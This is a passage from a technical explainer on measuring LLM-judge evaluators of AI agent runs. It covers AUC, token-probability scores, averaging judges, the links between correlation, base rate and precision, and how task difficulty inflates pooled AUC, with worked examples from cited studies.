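The error can also make a better evaluator look worse. A verdict-only evaluator that passes all four successes and three of the six failures has an AUC of (1 + 1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.750, below the graded evaluator's 0.771. But at a threshold that passes three failures, the graded evaluator passes only three of the four successes. A user who can accept a false positive rate of 0.5 should prefer the verdict-only evaluator.

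Muschelli suggests comparing a graded evaluator with a verdict-only one at a threshold, using the true positive rate and the share of negatives correctly rejected. For agent runs, the tester can lower the graded evaluator's threshold until its false positive rate matches the other evaluator's, then compare true positive rates. As with a prompt, it is best to tune that threshold on separate runs. The tester can instead get a graded score from the verdict-only evaluator, often without changing its prompt.

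### Scores from token probabilities

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the evaluator's verdict is a single token, the probabilities at that position contain a graded score, which is the one *SWE-RM* uses:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Dividing by the sum matters because the model also assigns some probability to other tokens, such as a line break or the start of an explanation, and the amount varies from run to run. Suppose one run has P(YES) = 0.45 and P(NO) = 0.05, while another has P(YES) = 0.60 and P(NO) = 0.30. The second run ranks higher on P(YES) alone, but the first ranks higher with the formula, scoring 0.90 to the second's 0.67.

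A grader's "YES", "Yes" and "yes" can be separate tokens, so the tester needs to add their probabilities. Some providers return only the few most likely tokens, so the less likely answer may be missing. When the grader gives nearly all the probability to one answer, many scores round to 1.00 or 0.00 and create ties, which the tester can avoid by storing log(P(YES)/P(NO)) at full precision.

Ratings allow the same approach. Instead of taking the most likely rating, the tester multiplies each rating by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose two runs both have 7 as their most likely rating, with probability 0.6. If the remaining 0.4 is on 8 for the first run and on 4 for the second, their average ratings are 7.4 and 5.8, and the tie disappears. (Some models write 10 as the two tokens "1" and "0", so the probability of a first "1" covers both the lowest and the highest rating. A scale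 from 1 to 9 avoids this.)

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared a grader's average rating with its most likely rating on pairs of chatbot responses in which one response was known to be better. They counted a tie as half correct, as AUC does. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. On the RewardBench benchmark, when the grader rated each response separately on a scale of 1 to 9 without written reasoning, using the average instead of the most likely rating raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

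Nearly all of this gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie scored half a point. The average rating was higher for the better response in 72% of those pairs. This adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4 percentage points. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points.

Asking for a finer rating was much less effective. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, while Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%. Models may keep using the same few numbers however many the scale allows.

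Written reasoning reduces the benefit of using probabilities, because after writing it a model puts most of its probability on the rating that fits the argument. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench responses separately, the standard deviation of its rating distribution, as a share of the scale, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Average ratings were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. Long agent runs differ from chatbot responses, though, and an evaluator that has to trace a bug through many files may gain more from reasoning than it loses in spread. A tester can try both on a set of tuning runs.

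Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that ranking by a grader's average rating usually works better than ranking by its most likely rating, in tests on summaries, dialogue, translations and other text. They tried scales from 1 to 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100 on 30 combinations of dataset and model, and each scale was the best in at least one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models overall agreed most closely with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10. But they measured agreement between the actual numbers, and AUC uses only the order of the scores, so their result does not settle which scale ranks best.

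Li, Zhao and colleagues also had each model score the same items on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. On open-ended tasks, the scores disagreed considerably even after conversion to a common range. A tester should therefore avoid computing one AUC from runs scored on different scales.

### Averaging calls and judges

A tester without access to token probabilities can ask the model to grade the same run several times and use the share of YES answers as the score. The tester has to set the sampling temperature above zero so that the answers can vary between calls. If the model answers YES to a run with probability *p*, the standard error of the share over *n* calls is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.8 and ten calls this is about 0.13, so ten calls often fail to separate that run from one with *p* = 0.7. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 64 calls.

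If the model answers without reasoning, the token probabilities from a single call give *p* directly. Repeated calls are more useful when the model reasons first, because each call can follow a different line of argument, and the token probabilities from one call reflect only the argument the model wrote in that call.

Averaging cannot remove an error that the model makes every time. Using several different models should help with this, but only if they make different mistakes. If *j* judges have errors of equal variance and every two judges' errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average error is

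*r* + (1 − *r*)/*j*

times the variance for one judge. Liu and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.78 among six small judges. Six judges then leave about 81% of the variance, compared with 17% if their errors were independent. Even an unlimited number of such judges would leave 78%.

A bad judge can make the average of several judges' scores worse than the best judge's scores alone. Liu and colleagues compared scores with human ratings using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree and equals 1 when they match. Across ten combinations of dataset and scale, weighting all six judges equally gave an average correlation of 0.304, while using the best single judge for each combination gave 0.341. The second figure is somewhat inflated because they identified the best judge from the test results. Their own method, which needs labelled examples for training,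 learns how much weight to give each judge on each item. It reached 0.383, but its lead over the best single judge could be due to chance.

Missing scores also distort averages. Suppose one of two judges usually gives scores 30 points lower than the other. If the harsher judge fails to score a run, that run's average rises by about 15 points even though the run is no better. To avoid this, the tester can average scores only for runs that every judge has scored, or first adjust each judge's scores to a common mean and spread.

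### Stated confidence and scores for single steps

Two studies from 2026 show how much the choice of score can matter for agents. Both tested signals from the agent itself, so their AUCs do not measure how well a separate evaluator performs. However, the same choices of score arise when an evaluator grades a run.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on three benchmarks of research questions, most of which require long web searches. The agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Its confidence at the last step had a mean AUC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.744 to 0.921. They also tried four measures based on the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote, such as how surprising its least likely token was. Stated confidence did better than all four in every combination, and the best of the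 four had a mean AUC of about 0.70.

These token measures show how predictable the agent's wording was, while the YES/NO formula uses the model's answer to a direct question about success. The study therefore supports asking about success, but it gives no reason to avoid token probabilities.

When confidence was measured made a large difference. Halfway through a run, no measure had a mean AUC above 0.60, and even at 90% of the way none reached 0.70. Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to agents changing direction. In 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a set of hard web searches, the agent explicitly switched to a new approach at least once, so confidence in an early approach did little to predict whether the final answer was correct. Averaging confidence over all the steps also did worse than using the last step alone. On a set of command-line tasks, where early actions are harder to undo,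 confidence halfway through was more informative, with AUCs from 0.66 to 0.78.

The agents' confidence was also poorly calibrated, averaging 65% at the end of the longer runs although only 31% succeeded.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested five models on four sets of tasks in which the agent calls tools and talks to a simulated user. One of their base scores is *sequence probability*, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an action. It gives one number per turn, so the tester needs a rule for combining the turns. For the model Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support tasks, the rule decided the result:

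| Rule for combining turns | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mean over all turns | 0.725 |
| Lowest turn | 0.50 |
| Last turn | 0.42 |
| First turn | 0.228 |

The smaller of the two classes had only 23 runs, so each value is uncertain, but the range is still striking. The first action in these tasks is usually a message to the user, and the first-turn score mostly reflects how predictable the wording of that message was. Sequence probability also falls with length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.99 each give 0.90, while a hundred give 0.37. A longer message can therefore get a lower score even if each of its tokens is just as probable.

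No rule worked everywhere. Using the mean for the same base score on airline tasks gave AUCs from 0.30 to 0.52 across the five models. Asking the agent directly whether it had succeeded was more reliable, but it also failed in some cases. Bouchard and Chauhan showed the agent its own run, asked this question, and used the probability of the answer "True" as the score. The AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 on general tool-use tasks and from 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks.

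An evaluator that grades each step separately also needs a rule for combining the grades into one score. The mean suits a run in which every step contributes a little, while the lowest grade is better when a single mistake makes the whole run fail. Under either rule, an agent gets no credit for noticing an error and fixing it, so one score for the completed run is usually a safer default. A tester who does combine step grades has to fix the rule in advance or choose it using separate runs.

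### When the AUC is well below 0.5

In Bouchard and Chauhan's full set of results for token-probability scores, 91 of 240 AUCs were below 0.5. For 21 of them, the whole 95% interval was below 0.5. If all 240 scores had been uninformative, chance would have produced about six such intervals. That comparison is rough because the 240 results share runs and models, but some of the reversed rankings are probably real.

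If a sign error isn't the cause of a low AUC, the score probably measures something other than success that happens to correlate with failure in the set. For instance, an agent might write short, predictable messages when it gives up and longer ones when it works through the problem. With few runs, chance can also produce a low AUC.

Reversing the score and reporting 1 − AUC would turn 0.228 into 0.772, but this uses the same labels to choose the direction and to measure the result. Even random scores then look useful, because every AUC below 0.5 moves above it. For four successes and six failures, random scores without ties have an average AUC of 0.5, but the average rises to 0.66 if the tester always reports the better direction. Trying several combining rules in both directions makes the problem worse.

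Reversing a score may also fail on the next set of tasks. Bouchard and Chauhan scored GPT-4o-mini runs by length-corrected sequence probability, taking the lowest value across turns. The AUC was 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks (where only 12 runs were in the smaller class). Reversing the score would improve it on telecom but make it worse than chance on retail. If the runs from a new domain were unlabelled, nobody would know which direction to use.

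Reversing a score's sign is fair when the reason comes from how the score is defined rather than from the labels. Any other reversal needs to be tested on fresh runs, with the direction fixed beforehand.

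## Reading AUC beside correlation, base rate and precision

Papers that check an evaluator against reference outcomes often report a correlation next to the AUC, and the two can give opposite impressions of the same scores. For example, the two biology benchmarks from earlier have AUCs of 0.79 and 0.77, which look respectable, but most readers would call their correlations of 0.24 to 0.30 weak. Most of the difference arises because few runs succeeded.

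### Two checks in full

In SpatialBench-Long, the benchmark on tissue data, 11 agents attempted each of 24 tasks three times, for a total of 792 runs. Diks and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as judges and averaged their rubric scores. For scBench-Long, the benchmark on single-cell data, they ran 17 agents on 21 tasks and again used four judges. Only 855 of the 1,068 runs had all four scores, so they compared successes with failures on runs that had at least three scores.

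| | SpatialBench-Long | scBench-Long |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 792 | 1,068 |
| Successes (base rate) | 47 (5.9%) | 125 (11.7%) |
| Mean rubric score of successes | 72.2% | 75.9% |
| Mean rubric score of failures | 45.8% | 58.7% |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pearson correlation with pass or fail | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Spearman correlation with pass or fail | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Pass rate in the top-scoring tenth of runs | 34.2% | 44.3% (47 of 106) |
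| Mean correlation between two judges | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Which evaluator did better depends on the statistic. The spatial evaluator has the higher AUC, though its 95% interval is wide (0.70 to 0.88). The single-cell evaluator has higher correlations and a higher pass rate among its top-scoring runs.

High scores were clearly associated with success on both benchmarks. Spatial runs in the top tenth by score were almost six times as likely to pass as the average spatial run, and they accounted for more than half of the spatial successes. But about two thirds of the runs in that tenth failed, and the pass rate fluctuated across the middle tenths without a clear trend.

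Diks and colleagues also compared the spatial scores with the "replicate pass rate", a measure of how well the same model did over repeated attempts at the same task. The Pearson correlation was 0.36. It was still 0.34 after they subtracted each task's average from both quantities, so differences in difficulty between tasks do not explain most of it. Despite its name, the pass rate seems to include partial credit for answers that were partly right. It was above zero for 275 of 714 runs, but 47 successes in groups of three could give a non-zero pass rate to at most 141 runs.

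The scores also depended on which model had produced the run. After Diks and colleagues adjusted for the task, the pass or fail label and the partial credit, models' average scores still ranged from 26.8 points below expectation to 11.6 points above. That 38-point range is wider than the 26-point gap between the average scores of successful and failed runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the most successes, with 8 in 72 runs, but its mean rubric score was 46.5%, compared with about 63% for GPT-5.4, which had 4 successes.

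The judges may prefer the style of some models, or the difference may be real. It is a little suspicious that all four judges came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also received the highest scores. But when Diks and colleagues read 75 runs by hand, they found that OpenAI and Anthropic models most often failed at the final decision, after a lot of sound analysis, while runs from xAI and Kimi models tended to be shallower. A rubric is supposed to give more credit for the sound analysis. The outcome labels can't show which explanation is right, because all these runs have the same label.

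### Why the correlation is so much lower than the AUC

Spearman's correlation, as *Metric Hub* (2026) defines it, is the ordinary Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of raw values. If one of the two variables is a pass or fail label and the scores have few ties, it depends on only two things, the AUC and the base rate *p*:

Spearman = 2√3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × (AUC − 0.5)

For the spatial runs, *p* is 0.059 and AUC is 0.79, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.24. For the single-cell runs it gives 0.30. Both match the published values, so the correlation adds no information beyond the AUC and the base rate.

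The formula follows from the average ranks of the two groups. As before, there are *m* successes and *n* failures, and *N* = *m* + *n*.

1. The labels take only two values, so their ranks do too. Pearson correlation does not change when a variable is shifted or rescaled, so we can use 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
2. Let *D* be the mean rank of the successes minus the mean rank of the failures. The covariance between the labels and the ranks of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*)*D*. The standard deviation of the labels is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and that of the ranks 1 to *N* is √((*N*² − 1)/12). Dividing the covariance by both gives Spearman = √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × *D* / √((*N*² − 1)/12).
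3. The ranks of the successes add up to *U* + *m*(*m* + 1)/2, and *U* is AUC × *m* × *n*. Their mean rank is therefore *n* × AUC + (*m* + 1)/2. By the same argument, the mean rank of the failures is *m* × (1 − AUC) + (*n* + 1)/2. Subtracting one from the other leaves *D* = *N* × (AUC − 0.5).
4. *N*/√(*N*² − 1) is almost exactly 1 unless the set is tiny, and √12 is 2√3, which gives the formula.

In the ten-run example, the successes have a mean rank of 7.125 and the failures 4.417. The difference is 2.708, or 10 × 0.2708. The formula gives a correlation of 0.46, and so does a direct calculation that allows for the one tie.

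A perfect evaluator has an AUC of 1, so its Spearman correlation is √3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is 0.87 at a base rate of 50% and only 0.41 at 5.9%. The correlation is below 1 because the evaluator gives different scores to different failures, while all failures have the same label. Spearman's correlation counts this spread of scores as disagreement with the labels, and at a base rate of 5.9% nearly all the runs are failures.

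| Base rate | Spearman, AUC of 1 | Spearman, AUC of 0.79 | Pearson, AUC of 0.79 (normal scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5.9% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 11.7% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Readers who know that a correlation can range from −1 to 1 will tend to judge 0.24 against 1, but the highest possible value was 0.41. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) warns that the attainable range is usually narrower for discrete variables, so the value alone may mislead. Dividing the correlation by its maximum always gives 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0.58 for the spatial runs, so it adds no information beyond the AUC.

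*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), a paper about language models, overstates how close Spearman's correlation and AUC are when it calls them "numerically equivalent" for discrete labels. Both statistics put the same evaluator ahead when two evaluators score the same runs with few ties. They may disagree across two sets with different base rates, as the biology benchmarks show.

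### Coarse scores and graded outcomes

The maximum of 0.41 applies only to scores with few ties. The 45 spatial runs that tied at zero are too few to matter. An evaluator that gives only pass or fail verdicts and is always right has a Spearman correlation of 1 at any base rate, because its ties match those in the labels.

Making a score coarser can therefore raise the correlation while lowering the AUC. In the ten-run example, reducing the full scores to a verdict with a cutoff of 80 lowers the AUC from 0.771 to 0.750 but raises the Spearman correlation from 0.46 to 0.61. A tester who chose between evaluators by correlation would prefer the verdict, even though it is just the same evaluator's scores with most of the information removed.

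If the reference outcome is graded, such as the share of tests passed, the maximum matters less because fewer runs share a label. This may partly explain why the spatial scores correlated at 0.36 with the partial-credit measure and 0.24 with pass or fail. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) defines a measure, CID, that keeps the AUC scale for graded outcomes. CID equals AUC when the outcome has two values. When both the outcome and the score are continuous, it equals (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the two variables put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

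### Pearson correlation and the gap between the means

Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, so AUC and the base rate do not fix its value. They do give a good idea of what to expect. Let *d* be the difference between the mean scores of the two groups, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. *Nonoverlap proportion and the representation of point-biserial variation* gives

Pearson = *d* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / √(1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*²)

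If the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, AUC is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *d*/√2. An AUC of 0.79 then corresponds to a *d* of 1.14. With that *d*, the formula gives a correlation of 0.26 at a base rate of 5.9% and 0.50 at a base rate of 50%.

The published spatial value is 0.24. For the single-cell runs, the same method predicts 0.32, and the published value is 0.29. Small differences like these are not surprising, because rubric scores are limited to between 0 and 100% and are unlikely to be exactly normal. If the Pearson correlation is much lower than expected, it is worth plotting the scores, since a few extreme values can lower it a lot while barely changing the AUC.

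A popular shortcut, Pearson = *d*/√(*d*² + 4), leaves out the base rate. *Meaningful Associations Redux* points out that it requires groups of equal size. For the spatial benchmark, it would give 0.50, about twice the published correlation.

The average success scored 26 points above the average failure, which is about one standard deviation of the scores, even though the Pearson correlation was only 0.24. Squaring the correlation makes the evaluator look even worse, because the scores account for only about 6% of the variance in the labels.

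### When a change in base rate also changes AUC

AUC does not depend on the base rate as long as the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. If we replaced every failed run with ten copies of it, the number of pairs and the number of wins would both rise tenfold, so the AUC would not change.

The base rate often changes because the standard for passing changes, which also moves runs between the success and failure groups. Dey and Zipunnikov (2019), in *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2*, model this by treating a yes or no outcome as a cutoff on a hidden continuous quantity, which for agent runs could be the quality of the work. They then measure how strongly the score correlates with that quantity, after putting both on a normal scale. An AUC of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 if half the cases are positive, but only about 0.4 if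 1% are.

An evaluator whose scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the quality of the work would have an AUC of about 0.68 if the better half of the runs passed, and about 0.8 if only the best 1% passed. The very best runs are easier to tell from all the rest than runs just above the middle are from runs just below it. So if one benchmark has a much stricter standard than another, equal AUCs don't show that the evaluator tracks quality equally well on both. These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions, and a pass or fail check on a final answer may not behave like a cutoff on quality.

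(Dey and Zipunnikov also give a formula that links Spearman's correlation to AUC, but it looks different from the one above because their definition does not average the ranks of tied labels. At an AUC of 0.5 and a base rate of 50%, their version of the correlation is 1.5. It should not be used with the output of standard software.)

### Precision at a low base rate

Someone who uses an evaluator to pick out good runs will want to know its *precision*, which is the share of passing runs that really succeeded. AUC does not show this. If *p* is the base rate,

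precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

Suppose a threshold passes 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Out of 1,000 runs with a base rate of 50%, it passes 400 successes and 100 failures, so precision is 80%. With a base rate of 5.9%, there are 59 successes and 941 failures. The same threshold passes 47 successes and 188 failures, and precision falls to 20%. The true and false positive rates, and the whole ROC curve, could be identical in both cases.

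The calculation is simpler with odds. The odds that a passing run is a success are the odds of success in the whole set multiplied by TPR/FPR. Here TPR/FPR is 4, so odds of about 1 to 16 become about 1 to 4. To reach 80% precision at this base rate while passing 80% of the successes, the evaluator would need a false positive rate of 1.3% instead of 20%.

Odds also help explain the pass rates in the top tenth of runs. Among these, 34% of spatial runs and 44% of single-cell runs passed, but the base rate was twice as high for single-cell runs. If both sets had a base rate of 50%, and the true and false positive rates at the two thresholds stayed the same, precision would be about 89% for the spatial evaluator and 86% for the single-cell one. That difference is too small to mean much.

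A tester who measures precision on a balanced set of runs can get a very misleading result. If the agents succeed 5% of the time in real use, the tester should recalculate precision with that base rate or measure it on runs with a similar success rate.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Because AUC doesn't measure precision, some researchers prefer the *precision-recall curve* when successes are rare. It plots precision against recall (another name for the true positive rate) as the threshold falls. For random scores, the area under this curve is the base rate, while ROC AUC is 0.5.

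In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated scores for a balanced set of 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, and for an unbalanced set of 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives. In one simulation, at a threshold that found half the positives, the balanced set had 160 false positives and the unbalanced set had 1,600. Precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, while the ROC curve looked the same. They argue that people who look at ROC curves for unbalanced data easily miss this drop in precision.

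Their simulations also include two classifiers with the same AUC, 0.8, but different score distributions. In the first, the positives' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the negatives' scores cluster near 0, so a high score is strong evidence of a positive. In the second, the negatives' scores are spread evenly and the positives' scores cluster near 1, so a low score is strong evidence of a negative. The table applies these distributions to agent runs with a base rate of 5.9%.

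| Successes that pass | High scores reliable: FPR | High scores reliable: precision | Low scores reliable: FPR | Low scores reliable: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 89% | 5.4% | 19% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 34% | 15.9% | 17% |
| 80% | 41.0% | 11% | 33.1% | 13% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 6% | 68.4% | 8% |

Two evaluators can both have an AUC of 0.8 but suit different tasks. If the first has reliable high scores and the second has reliable low scores, the first would be much better for picking a small number of good runs, and the second would be better for throwing out bad runs while keeping nearly all the good ones. The second can discard 32% of the failures while losing 1% of the successes, whereas the first can discard only 4% of the failures for the same loss.

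Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar pattern in real data. They tested five programs that look for genes of microRNAs, which are small RNA molecules, on a set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest ROC AUC, 0.886, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower ROC AUC, 0.772, and a larger precision-recall area, 0.106. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe every program except MiRFinder as close to random in precision. This slightly understates their precision, since random scores would have an area of about 0.008 on this set, but most of what these programs flagged would still be false alarms.

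McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue against the related claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is better for comparing models whenever positives are rare. They found 424 papers that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

Their main argument is that the two areas weight mistakes differently. ROC AUC equals 1 minus the average false positive rate when each success's score is used in turn as the threshold. The precision-recall area uses the same false positive rates but divides each one by the share of all runs that score above its threshold. Few runs score above a high threshold, so this division gives mistakes near the top of the ranking much more weight.

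Suppose, for example, that ten runs include two successes, ranked second and ninth. The AUC is 8/16 = 0.5. Moving either success up one place puts one more success-failure pair in the right order and raises the AUC to 0.5625. A simple measure of the precision-recall area is average precision, the mean of the precision values at each success. It starts at (1/2 + 2/9)/2 = 0.361. Moving the second-ranked success to first place raises it to 0.611, while moving the ninth-ranked success to eighth place raises it to only 0.375.

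The example would work the same way at any base rate, which is why McDermott and colleagues say that rarity is the wrong reason to choose the area under the precision-recall curve. They recommend it when false positives are expensive and only the highest-scoring cases will be used, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly tests. They recommend ROC AUC when missed positives are the main worry, or when nobody yet knows how the scores will be used.

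They also show that the precision-recall area can favour groups with a high base rate. In one simulation, two groups had base rates of 5% and 1%, and at each step a program tried 15 small random changes to the ranking and kept the best. Choosing by ROC AUC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by precision-recall area made the ranking within the 1% group worse. On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar base rates, but the bias tended to grow as the base rates moved further apart. With agent runs, the two groups could be easy and hard tasks, and choosing an evaluator by precision-recall area could then mainly reward good ranking on the easy tasks, where most of the successes are.

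The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier show that a reader needs precision to know how far to trust a passing run, and that classifiers with equal AUCs can perform very differently among the highest scores. McDermott and colleagues dispute neither point. They accept that a precision-recall curve can be useful for showing how a model will perform, but object to using the area under it as a general replacement for AUC. Saito and Rehmsmeier do use that area to compare classifiers, but they mainly recommend the curve itself.

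When checking an evaluator, it makes sense to report AUC with the numbers of successes and failures, along with precision and the true positive rate at any threshold someone plans to use. A precision-recall area needs the base rate and a statement of which class is positive. If the spatial benchmark counted failures as the positive class, random scores would have a precision-recall area of about 0.94.

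### Agreement among judges

The highest correlations in the two biology papers are between judges. On the spatial runs, the average correlation between two judges was 0.93 and the lowest was 0.91, and their scores for the same run differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. On the single-cell runs, the average correlation was 0.90, the lowest was 0.87, and the average difference was 7.6 points.

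These figures show that the scores are repeatable, so a developer who replaced one judge with another would get nearly the same ranking of runs. That ranking could still be wrong. For example, four judges that scored every run by the length of its final report would agree perfectly, whether or not long reports were more likely to be correct.

It would be unfair to set 0.93 directly against 0.24, because two graded scores can reach a correlation of 1 and a graded score and a rare label cannot. But high agreement among judges does show how little more judging would help. If the judges are about equally good and their individual errors are independent, the average of *j* judges has a reliability of

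*j* × *r* / (1 + (*j* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the correlation between two judges. Four judges with an *r* of 0.93 have a reliability of 0.98. A standard correction for random error divides the correlation with the outcome by the square root of the reliability. This raises 0.24 to 0.242, which is roughly what an unlimited number of similar judges would achieve. The rest of the gap between scores and outcomes comes from errors that the judges share or from the outcome labels.

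High agreement between judges can hide a problem. All four spatial judges ranked the models that produced the runs in broadly the same order, and all placed Gemini 3.5 Flash low even though it tied for the most successes. Because the judges used the same rubrics, their agreement doesn't amount to four independent confirmations of that order. Diks and colleagues suggest that the rubrics or the answer key may be at fault in this case. Having experts read a sample of the Gemini runs would help to check this.

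## Separating task difficulty from the quality of a run

An evaluator could get a good AUC on most benchmarks without reading any runs, by estimating each task's difficulty from its description and giving high scores to every run of an easy task. Most successes come from easy tasks and most failures from hard ones, so the successes would usually score higher. But the scores wouldn't distinguish good attempts from bad attempts at the same task.

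*Pooled AUC* pairs every success with every failure, regardless of task or agent. *Same-task AUC* uses only pairs in which the same agent attempted the same task. Both runs in these pairs faced the same difficulty, so a score that reflects only difficulty is tied between them.

### How pooled AUC divides into two parts

Call all the runs of one agent at one task a *group*. Every success-failure pair lies either inside one group or across two, so pooled AUC is a weighted average:

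pooled AUC = *w* × same-task AUC + (1 − *w*) × cross-task AUC

Here *w* is the share of pairs that lie inside one group. Cross-task AUC covers all the other pairs, including those in which two different agents attempted the same task. To find *w*, multiply the successes by the failures in each group, add up the products, and divide by the total number of pairs:

*w* = (sum over groups of successes × failures) / (all successes × all failures)

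*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One agent attempted each task ten times and solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. Suppose every run of the first task scores 0.9 and every run of the second scores 0.1, whatever the agent did.

| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Result |
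|---|---|---|---|
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 wins |
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 loss |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 9 ties |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 9 ties |

The pooled AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.900, which most readers would call very good. The same-task AUC is 0.500, because all 18 same-task pairs are ties. Those 18 are out of 100 pairs, so *w* is 0.18. The cross-task AUC is 81/82 = 0.988, and the weighted average, 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988, is again 0.900.

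*w* shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If *K* groups all had the same numbers of successes and failures, *w* would be 1/*K*, or 0.2% for 500 tasks. It is usually even smaller, because a group with only one outcome contributes no same-task pairs but still adds runs to the total. In one set of 5,000 runs, ten for each of 500 tasks, *w* was 0.068%. If an evaluator's same-task AUC on those runs rose from 0.5 to 1 while its cross-task AUC stayed the same, its pooled AUC would rise by only 0.0003.

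The same arithmetic applies to SpatialBench-Long, where each agent attempted each task three times. A group of three with both outcomes has exactly two success-failure pairs. The 47 successes could belong to at most 47 such groups, so at most 94 of about 35,000 pairs compare two attempts by one agent at one task. The benchmark's AUC of 0.79 therefore tells us almost nothing about how well the rubric scores rank repeated attempts. (The earlier result with task averages subtracted concerned partial credit, not pass or fail.)

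### How high a score can get without the run

Several studies have measured the AUC of scores that contain no information about the run. Ge and colleagues predicted whether coding agents would succeed on tasks that their predictor had not seen in training. They gave each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and modelled the chance of success as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

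This is the *Rasch model*, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives an agent a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the agent's ability. Ge and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each new task from its description, the repository, the tests and the official fix. On SWE-bench Verified, their predictions had an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.786 for a version given only the problem description and 0.718 for predictions based only on the agent's average success rate. A Rasch model fitted to all the results, including those it was predicting, had an AUC of 0.945.

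An evaluator with a pooled AUC of 0.80 on runs by many agents may therefore do no better than predictions made before the agents start.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026) show in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* how much of such a figure can come from the agents alone. Their data cover 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 agents. When they assigned every task the same difficulty, the AUC was still 0.715. The predictions then depend only on the agents' ability, so the AUC is the chance that, in a random pair of one successful and one failed run, the successful run came from the stronger agent. This is above 0.5 because stronger agents succeed more often. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, even though those predictions cannot distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. The fitted difficulties gave 0.937.

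The effect also appears when a single language model answers reasoning problems. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, scored 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 without reading the solutions or the problems. Each solution's score was the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was whether that attempt had succeeded. These scores separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC of 0.873.

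Bulut then rebuilt a published test that seemed to show that a model's internal state after only four tokens predicts whether its solution will be correct. The rebuilt predictor had a pooled AUC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect solutions to compare within each problem, its AUC was 0.496. Bulut attributes the higher pooled AUC to information about the problem that the internal state still carries at that point. This information fades as the model writes more, and the pooled AUC fell to about 0.55 by the 32nd token.

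The gap is often smaller but still large. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tests scores based on how certain a model is about its next tokens. One score had an AUC of 0.801 on pairs from different questions and 0.583 on pairs from the same question. About 99% of the pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUC was 0.799. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports a sharp drop when correct and incorrect solutions come from the same question.

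### Repeated runs by the same agent

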